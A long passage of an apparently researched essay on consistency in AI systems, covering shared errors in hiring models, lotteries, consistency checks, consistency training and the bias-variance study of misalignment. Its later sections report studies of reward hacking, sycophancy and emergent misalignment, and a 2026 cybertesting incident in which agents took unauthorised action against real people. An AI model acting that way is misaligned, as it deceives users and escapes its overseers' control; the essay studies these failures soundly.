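Part of the explanation may be that applicants can play the games only once every 330 days. Someone who plays badly one afternoon takes the same results to every pymetrics employer for most of a year. If each employer gave its own test, a bad day would be occasion noise and would probably affect only one application.

Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment as a comparison, in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the clustering may be specific to companies that share a vendor.

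That evidence is weaker than it looks. The earlier researchers designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ, and a weak one will get more rejections than average from any group of competent employers, even if they decide independently. The study also didn't test whether playing the games well predicts good work, so it can't show how many of the rejections were wrong.

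To better estimate how much applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants applied only to positions similar to those they had really chosen, they needed 25 applications each to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

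### How often different language models make the same mistake

Employers that buy models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

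Later studies also found shared errors, but to very different degrees. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from other research. Some of the models' correlation may come from events that surprised everyone. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of the same model. At those correlations, ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and ten copies to about 1.4.

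Because of this overlap, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave instead of counting their providers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) aims to train models that are individually accurate but err together less often.

Kim and colleagues also simulated what shared errors do to job applicants. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them were presumably unsuitable. If the firms had ranked people at random, the expected figure would have been 0.3%.

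A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, gave results more favourable to sharing a model. When all the firms used one model, the people they hired got jobs higher on their own lists of preferences, since anyone with an offer tended to have several to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Firms hired the best candidates when each used one of the latest models. Those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones, but they were more accurate.

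### Using a lottery for scarce places

If the worry is that the same people lose every time, organisations could let chance decide some cases. Creel and Hellman suggest that an employer keep several models that are about equally accurate and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and another all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan has no chance anywhere. If every employer picks between the two at random, both Juan and Alice have a chance at each firm, and the number of mistakes stays the same.

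Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries more generally. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with claims to something scarce should each get a chance of receiving it in proportion to the strength of their claim. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving a kidney transplant and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first would completely override a claim that is almost as strong. A weighted lottery would give them a 51% and a 49% chance of getting the kidney.

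The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such lotteries are unfair when the claims are very unequal. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with patients whose chances of survival are 99% and 1%. This lottery seems much worse than the one in the first example because in one draw out of a hundred, someone who would almost certainly have lived loses the kidney to someone who will almost certainly die anyway. The average loss can't explain the difference, because the weighted lottery lowers the recipient's expected chance of survival by about one percentage point in both examples, from 51% to 50% in the first and from 99% to 98% in the second.

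Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a lottery only for people near the cut-off. If 400 people apply for 100 places, the top 50 get a place outright and the next 100 enter a weighted lottery for the other 50. In one of their simulations, this reduced the expected benefit by 2% but, when there were more than two organisations, cut by more than 20% the share of people whom every organisation rejected. They also tested the method on Swiss records, using it to identify people who would stay unemployed for at least a year. The loss was only 0.8%, probably because the predictions for people near the cut-off were too similar to separate them reliably.

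Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness requires lotteries among people with unequal claims. They point out that Broome gives no real argument for such lotteries, and suggest that fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They add that even if Broome is right, a lottery with the wrong odds can be worse than none. If the fair chances are 90% and 10%, always choosing the stronger candidate comes closer to them than tossing a coin does.

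The random variation in a language model's answers has the same weakness. If a model approves one application in 70% of runs and another in 40%, those rates depend on its training and the wording of the prompt, and nobody has checked that they match the strength of each applicant's claim. Jain and colleagues similarly reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because social biases often concentrate its bad outcomes on marginalised groups. They also rule out lotteries in criminal justice. Defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals, so a court can give each of them the right verdict.

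## Using consistency as a test when the right answer is unknown

Courts and insurers often cannot look up the right decision, but they can ask an AI system about the same case in two ways and compare the answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. This makes consistency useful as a test even to people who don't value it for its own sake. But training a system to pass the test can make its mistakes harder to find.

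### How a contradiction reveals an error

Suppose an insurer asks a model whether the policy covers the damage in each of 100 claims, then asks whether the policy leaves the damage in each claim uncovered. If the model says yes to both questions about a claim, or no to both, one of those answers must be wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 20 claims has therefore made at least 20 mistakes in 200 answers, an error rate of at least 10%.

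In general, let d be the share of cases on which the two answers conflict, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates on the two versions of the question. Every conflict contains at least one error, so d can't be larger than e₁ + e₂. Dividing by two gives

average error rate ≥ d / 2

The two underwriters' quotes gave a minimum average error of $3,600 by the same reasoning.

The minimum may be far below the real error rate. On the 80 claims where the model agreed with itself, it could have been right both times or wrong both times, so its error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If the model never contradicts itself, the range is 0% to 100%, and the insurer has learned nothing about its accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest using self-consistency scores to flag models that may need human oversight or outside evaluation rather than self-checks. That seems sensible, since a model that always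 agrees with itself will rarely catch its own mistakes.

The argument also requires that the two questions are equivalent and have only one right answer. If the insurer had asked whether the policy "excludes" the damage, a model could correctly say no to both questions when the policy doesn't mention that kind of damage.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for testing systems that may be better than any human at a task. The tester picks a rule that the right answers must obey, then looks for answers that break it.

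Chess programs play better than people, so Fluri and colleagues tested one called Leela Chess Zero. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Across 200,000 such positions, changing the board's orientation moved the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. These failures are rare, but a beginner could recognise them as mistakes.

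Letting Leela search eight times as many moves reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also wrote a program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela more inconsistent, and it found up to nine times as many serious failures as random testing. Passing a random test is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than finding no contradictions in a deliberate search.

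The researchers also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. The chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. Forecasts should also obey Bayes' rule. The chance of A times the chance of B given A should equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B, because each product is the chance that A and B both happen. The table shows how often GPT-4 broke each rule by a wide margin, before and after the researchers told it to come up with the opposite question and answer both together.

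| Rule | Original prompt | Prompt that adds the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite forecasts add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording makes no difference | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new prompt helped only with the rule it was designed for. Inconsistency increased on the other two rules. Those increases may be due to chance, since they come from only 104 and 51 sets of questions, but there is no sign that GPT-4 became more consistent in general.

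Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the records of 1,560 defendants, along with versions in which the record was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse. We can tell this is wrong without knowing who should get bail. But a model that denied bail to everyone would also pass the test.

### Forecasts that someone could bet against

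A yes-or-no test treats a tiny contradiction and a huge one alike. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead measured how much money a trader could make from a model's contradictions. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and is willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that party wins. A trader can sell it a ticket on each party for a total of $1.20. Only one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and makes at least 20 cents. (Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate betting market, but the principle is the same.)

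They tested models from 2024 on ten rules and compared the results with the accuracy of the forecasts. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Across all ten rules, more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency.

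Some consistency rules predicted accuracy much better than others. One of the best requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of both, and the correlation between following this rule and being accurate reached 0.92. The rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening should add up to 100% was a much worse predictor. On questions drawn from news articles, models that followed it better were slightly less accurate.

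A forecaster can satisfy some consistency rules without knowing anything. If it answers 50% to every question, it gives the same answer to every rewording, and its forecasts for opposite events always add up to 100%. It fails the rule about A and B, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may be one reason that rule is more informative.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve forecasts by removing the contradictions. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together. For example, if the model gave an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the program would change both to 50%. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they did not become reliably more accurate. In the example, moving from 60% to 50% makes the forecast more accurate if the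 event doesn't happen and less accurate if it does, and the contradiction alone doesn't show which will happen.

### Preference cycles and value ladders

Choices can contradict each other too. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has a preference cycle. If they will pay a dollar for each swap to a drink they prefer, after three swaps they have their original drink and three dollars less. An observer can see that something is wrong without a view on which drink is best.

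*Incoherent Values?* describes a test for such cycles in language models. It starts with 100 outcomes, such as "A human is happy for ten minutes", and adds three better and three worse versions of each to form a seven-step ladder. The ladder for this example runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt. When the models had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

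The models did much worse when they compared each step with something unrelated, such as saving an alligator's life. A model that values happiness should choose it more often as it becomes more intense. But GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose it less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth. Across all the models and settings, the choices followed the right order only 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% in one setting and 58.6% in another. Turning on reasoning generally raised the scores.

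Some of these reversals could be chance. In the alligator example, GLM made each choice only 20 times. If its true rates were 50% for one step and 60% for the next, it would still choose the second less often than the first in about one test in five. The models are probably more coherent than 59.5% suggests, though it's hard to say by how much.

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found another kind of contradiction in people's preferences. Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $15 and another a 20% chance of $60, so both are worth $12 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

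Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 do this as well. The models gave their choices and prices for 28 pairs of gambles in separate conversations. A model's choices and prices ranked the two gambles differently 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. Random variation explains part of this. If a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of runs and prices it higher in 35%, a randomly selected choice and pair of prices will conflict 59% of the time. But at least 45% would conflict however the runs were matched, because that is the gap between 80% and 35%. This minimum averaged 34% at the lowest settings and 27% at the highest, so most of the disagreement was systematic.

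When two gambles are worth about the same, either choice is reasonable. The contradiction matters more to a business that uses one model to both recommend and price deals, because the model may recommend one deal but price the other higher.

### What a model's choices imply about its aims

If a model's choices are coherent enough, researchers can infer from them what the model is in effect trying to achieve. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever it thinks the probability is above 20%. At exactly 20%, it is indifferent between a 20% risk of missing the disease and an 80% risk of a false alarm, so it must be treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm.

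Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used this method on four models and four medical tasks, including diagnosing diabetes and heart disease. They asked each model for a probability and, separately, a decision, with deferring as an option. They then calculated the costs that best explained its decisions. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with these costs. But all the models had trouble describing the costs when asked and adopting different ones when told to.

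Asking a model about its aims may not reveal the aims it acts on. A hospital could ask a model how bad a missed diagnosis is, get a sensible answer, and still receive decisions based on a different trade-off.

### Penalising violations of rational choice

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Andrews proposes using such contradictions in training. The proposal relies on representation theorems, which prove that choices obey certain rules, or axioms, if and only if some objective could explain them all. A developer could therefore penalise a model for breaking the axioms without deciding what its objective should be.

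In the simplest version, which deals with probabilities, the penalty is the profit that a trader could guarantee from bets with a total face value of $1. If a model gives rain and no rain a 60% chance each, the trader can sell it a ticket on each outcome for 30 cents, with each ticket paying 50 cents if its outcome happens. The trader collects 60 cents and pays out 50 in either case, so the penalty is 0.1. If no combination of bets guarantees a profit, the penalty is zero.

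A second version deals with spending. Suppose a model has $12 and buys 2 apples and 5 pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. The next day the prices are swapped, and it buys 5 apples and 2 pears. On each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $9, so its first purchase suggests that it prefers the first basket, and its second suggests the opposite. The contradiction disappears only if we shrink its budget by a quarter when working out what it could have afforded, so the penalty is 0.25. A third version tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together when it invests money under uncertainty.

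The proposal is attractive because a computer can generate any number of these problems and mark them without knowing the right answers. However, Andrews has not yet tested it by training a model, and acknowledges that a model that obeyed every axiom would have well-defined beliefs and aims, "but both could be terrible". It could assign certainty to falsehoods and have a harmful aim, and the penalty would still be zero. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as a supplement to other training.

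Andrews also cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on the spending test, higher than people did. Those tests were fairly easy, with only two goods and few budgets. The same model sometimes became more willing to grant bail when a defendant's record got worse, so a model that is coherent in one area may not be coherent in another.

People also disagree about which axioms a rational agent should obey. The strictest axioms rule out preferring a known risk to an unknown one, though that preference might be sensible caution in an AI system.

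### Consistency as a measure of philosophical skill

Philosophy is especially hard to mark. Experts disagree about whether insects are conscious, for example, so a developer can't reward a model for giving the right answer. But experts can agree that a model should give the same answer when someone rewords the question. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld ran a small experiment to see whether this kind of consistency correlates with better philosophical judgment.

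He used a collection of critiques of arguments, in which models have to rate the critiques, and made 398 slightly reworded versions of them. For each model, he measured how much the ratings changed with the wording and how well the model ranked the original critiques. A model that gave everything the same rating would look perfectly consistent, so he divided the changes by how much the model's ratings varied overall.

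| Comparison | Number compared | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 32 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Nano with different prompts and temperatures | 116 | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with different prompts and temperatures | 105 | 0.03 |

More consistent models made fewer errors, but the link is weak. The 0.38 figure leaves out one extremely inconsistent model, and including it lowers the figure to 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and fairly weak model, was among the most consistent. More capable models may also simply be better at both tasks.

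The comparison within one model is more relevant to training, because a developer can change the prompt. For GPT-5 Nano, consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in errors (0.24 squared), and for Haiku 3 almost none. Both measurements were noisy, which tends to hide a real correlation, so larger samples might show a stronger one. At present, picking the prompt with the most consistent ratings would be a poor way to find the prompt with the best ratings.

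### Backing down and correcting a mistake

The tests described so far compare answers to separate questions. A model can also contradict itself within a conversation because the user pushes back. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users even when they are wrong.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations. According to University of Arizona News' *Study*, some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. Marvin Slepian, a cardiologist and the senior researcher, warned that someone relying on such a model for a critical decision might or might not act "based simply on chance". All seven were easier to mislead about obscure topics. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to repeat misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. These models are now old, and newer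 ones may be harder to mislead.

Four of the models corrected 100% of their errors when they got a second chance. But a model that reversed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would also correct all its mistakes on yes-or-no questions, and it would abandon all its right answers too. A fair test therefore has to challenge both right and wrong answers and count the changes separately.

Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user then challenges every answer.

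| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Answers changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Changes its mind at random | 30% | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| Reconsiders carefully | 5% | 75% | 19% | 91% |

The first model is the steadiest, but the third is the most useful, so someone who measured only how often the models changed their answers would prefer the wrong one. The reason for a change is what matters. A model should reconsider when a user points out an arithmetic mistake or supplies a missing document, because it then has new information. A user who only repeats a claim more forcefully adds very little.

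### Training models to be consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the strongest case for training models to be consistent. They point out that developers usually judge each answer separately, which can't reveal some kinds of failure. For example, a model's praise for an essay may look reasonable, and the sycophancy shows only when the model criticises the same essay after a different user says they dislike it. Pres and colleagues also argue that it is often easier to say how two answers should be related than to say what either should be.

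They suggest adding consistency to the usual goal of training:

total score = usual score + λ × consistency score

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. Keeping the usual score matters because a model trained only for consistency could learn to give vague, overcautious answers that never contradict each other. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this risk, as well as the risk that too much consistency could make a model rigid, and they don't argue for perfect consistency.

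*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. In the first, the researchers recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then added a misleading opinion, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to give the same answer. In the second, they trained the model so that the numbers it computes internally stayed close to those for the plain question.

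Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models less sycophantic without making them less accurate on the general exam MMLU. After training with the second method, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, resisted the user's wrong suggestion 64% of the time, up from 49%.

The model supplies its own training answers, so developers don't have to write new ones whenever they change their guidelines. But if it gets the plain question wrong, it learns to repeat that mistake whatever the user thinks. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behaviour on the plain question and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In their sycophancy test, the users always suggested a wrong answer, so the results don't show whether the trained models would still accept a correct suggestion.

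In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly. They first trained open models to show one of four faults. Some models cheated on tasks by exploiting loopholes (reward hacking). Others learned from bad advice, such as risky financial tips, to behave badly more generally (emergent misalignment). A third group relied on accidental clues, and a fourth agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both methods that Irpan and colleagues used. The table shows how those two methods changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points.

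| Fault | Training on internal numbers | Training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on accidental clues | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The same methods that reduced sycophancy at Google DeepMind increased it here. Africa and Mani explain that the training spreads the way a model already answers the plain question. The earlier models usually answered it well, but their own were often already sycophantic. Results for the other five methods support this explanation. Those methods increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in basic Llama models, but had almost no effect on versions that had already been through ordinary training with human feedback.

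Africa and Mani suspect that consistency training removes faults that vary and strengthens those that are stable. Their sycophantic models gave much the same flattering reply every time, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. This fits the results but isn't the whole explanation, because reward hacking also fell when the researchers trained models on their own most likely answers without selecting for consistency. Sycophancy barely changed under that training. So part of the improvement in reward hacking probably came from training on the models' own text, while selecting for consistency seems to have made sycophancy worse.

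Africa and Mani created these faults on purpose, so their results don't show that consistency training usually makes ordinary models worse. A developer should fix stable faults before training for consistency, then test the model again afterwards. The second test matters because Africa and Mani saw scores for complying with harmful requests rise in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to an average of 0.113.

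When a model's stated rules conflict with its behaviour, consistency can also leave open which of the two should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that the rules they state match what they do. Suppose a model says it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies with one. The training can make the model refuse the request, or it can relax the stated rule to permit it. Either change removes the contradiction, but only the first helps if the rule was a good one, so someone still has to decide whether the rule or the behaviour was right.

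### When people's own answers change

Developers often settle such questions by asking people what they want. That works best if people give stable answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children they had, how long they had waited and how many years the transplant would add to their lives. The main results cover 404 people who took part in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order each time.

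On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less so when they had to weigh several advantages against each other. For a comparison at the top of that range, even a model that always gave each person's most common answer would disagree with about a fifth of that person's answers. Simple models that Keswani and colleagues trained on people's choices were also worse at predicting the least consistent participants.

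Some of the changes were probably noise from tiredness or inattention, and others may have been real changes of mind. Over the sessions, some people began to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They could have worked out what mattered to them or been getting bored, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

This makes it unclear what a model should be consistent with. If someone gives the kidney to the parent of three on Monday, but on Thursday gives it to the patient who has waited longest, a model could follow the first answer, the second or some average of the two. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the person has adopted new values or just answered carelessly. A developer could show people both of their answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. Averaging would be reasonable if the difference were only noise, but it could give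 too much weight to a view the person has thought about and rejected.

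## Steady misalignment and erratic failure

An AI system can fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by making erratic mistakes that serve no goal. A capable system that keeps working towards a bad goal could do great damage and might resist attempts to stop it, while an erratic one is more likely to cause accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the distinction between bias and noise to measure which kind of failure is more common in language models. They did the research in summer 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

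### Splitting a model's error in two

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models how likely each option was to be right. They measured each forecast's error by its cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right option. The error is zero when that probability is one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

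To separate bias from variance, they needed a typical forecast for each question. They took the geometric mean of each option's probability over all the runs, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Write y for the right answer (100% on one option), f for the forecast in a single run and f̄ for the typical forecast. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Then

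average of (−Σ y log f) = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

where the sum runs over the options. The left side is the error. On the right, the first term is the bias squared and the second is the variance. (The paper's own version leaves out the minus sign in its middle expression.)

The equation holds because of the rescaling, which divides each geometric mean by their sum, Z. The bias term then equals the error plus log Z, and the variance term equals −log Z, so the two add up to the error.

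Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 90% in half its runs and 10% in the other half. Using natural logarithms, its error is 0.105 in the good runs and 2.303 in the bad ones, or 1.204 on average. The geometric mean of each option's probabilities is 0.3, and rescaling the two means to sum to 1 gives a typical forecast of 50% for each option. The bias is −log 0.5, or 0.693, and the variance is −log 0.6, or 0.511. If the model had given the right option 10% every time, its error would have been 2.303, all of it bias.

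Hägele and colleagues then define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance, summed over all questions / error, summed over all questions

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error in every run, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. In the two-option example it is 0.511 / 1.204, or 42%.

This is a share, so it can rise while a model improves.

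| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Newer model | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% |

The newer model in this invented example has less bias and less variance. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell more.

Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the mean squared error, has a simpler meaning for tests that a model either passes or fails. If a model passes a test in a share p of its runs, and a pass counts as 1, its mean squared error is 1 − p, its bias squared is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that the model would pass if it retried a randomly chosen failure.

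### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaging

Hägele and colleagues tested the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, along with Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general questions from MMLU, and questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. They also tried to fix software bugs from SWE-bench. Each model handled each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and ran each version three times, so the variance reflects both the prompt and the random sampling of answers.

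The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher for questions that a model reasoned about longer on average. It was also higher for coding tasks that took more steps.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question in which the model reasoned for longer than its median with runs in which it reasoned for less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. Yet when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore doesn't seem to cause erratic answers by itself. An unusually long run may be a sign that the model is struggling.

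On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every run. The researchers chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in the set, so it isn't typical. But anyone who had asked the question only once could have reported either answer as the model's attitude to being disconnected.

The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their error-incoherence also fell on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, because bias shrank faster than variance, though the upward trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not.

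The researchers also trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models finished closer to that point, and again their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, these models ran at temperature 0 from thousands of different starting points, so the variance measures how much the result depended on where a model started, not how much a model changed its answer to the same question.

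Their remaining evidence on intelligence is an earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 AI models, humans, other organisms and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence about AI errors, because the coherence rankings record six people's impressions of how far each subject pursues a consistent set of goals.

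As theory predicts, averaging several of o4-mini's forecasts reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of forecasts and didn't change the bias. For the older model in the table, averaging ten runs would cut the variance from 0.10 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.30 to 0.21. Error-incoherence would fall to about 5%, so the model would be much steadier, but nearly all of its remaining error would be bias. Agents also often can't average their actions. Ten draft emails can be compared before one is sent, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't go back and compare alternatives.

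Hägele and colleagues think these results suggest that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their blog post about the paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They still worry about systems that steadily pursue a badly chosen goal because developers trained them to, and argue that this problem deserves relatively more research.

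The language models tested are all now well behind the leading ones. Agents in late 2026 often work for much longer without supervision, so the finding about length matters more today if it still holds. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on current models.

Other studies of older models suggest that steady failure was already common. In Mehta's coding experiment, 68% of GPT-5's failed runs came from tasks on which all five of its patches were wrong, so its error-incoherence, counted by whole tasks, was below one third. Running those tasks again would rarely have helped. Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between runs became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors did not. This matches Hägele and colleagues' results on easy questions, but not the trend on their hardest ones.

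### What "incoherence" leaves out

The first version of the paper called its measure simply "incoherence". A critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this name is very misleading. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't stick to a plan, but the paper measures only how much a model's errors vary between runs. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model gets almost everything right, but it would score as almost completely incoherent because nearly all of its tiny error is variance. A rock would score as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing.

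The objection to the word is right. The rock is a weaker point because the question is what happens in highly capable systems, as a commenter who defended the paper replied. Another commenter noted that random behaviour can be the best behaviour. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses moves at random, and a tester who treated one move as correct would mistake good play for noise.

One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the name had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout, but its abstract still suggests that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents and be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

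The same reply mentions another kind of consistency that the paper didn't study, which is whether a model's errors within a single run fit together. This is a serious gap, because an agent could adopt a harmful aim in one run out of five and pursue it skilfully until that run ends. Its behaviour would be erratic across runs but steady within the bad ones.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of its 43. If we count a run without unauthorised action as a success, Mythos 5's error-incoherence was 34/43,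 or 79%, so by the paper's measure this was mostly a variance problem. But AISI describes the activity as sustained, so "accident" seems the wrong word. AISI reports that no real harm resulted. It had switched off some safety filters and allowed internet access, so the rate of unauthorised action doesn't apply to ordinary use.

### Other explanations for the results

The critical post also disputes the findings on size, noting that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Hægele and colleagues' revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which is fair. The results suggest that larger models won't automatically become steadier on hard questions, but they don't show that greater intelligence generally makes errors more erratic.

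Simple arithmetic may explain part of the trend on hard questions. A small model that always fails a test has an error-incoherence of zero on it, while a larger model has one of 50% only because it passes half the time. On easy questions the trend can go the other way, because a better model stops making occasional slips and is left with a few mistakes that it makes every time.

The result on length isn't trivial, though one commenter considered it so because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. Those extra mistakes could have been the same in every run. For example, a model that doesn't understand a hard question might give the same tempting wrong answer thirty times.

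Longer runs on the same question may end in more varied answers for other reasons. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument could support several. Answers would then vary more in longer runs even if the models had no particular tendency to become erratic. A model may also lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier. Researchers could test for this by repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the failures disappeared, the problem would be the model's memory more than its goals.

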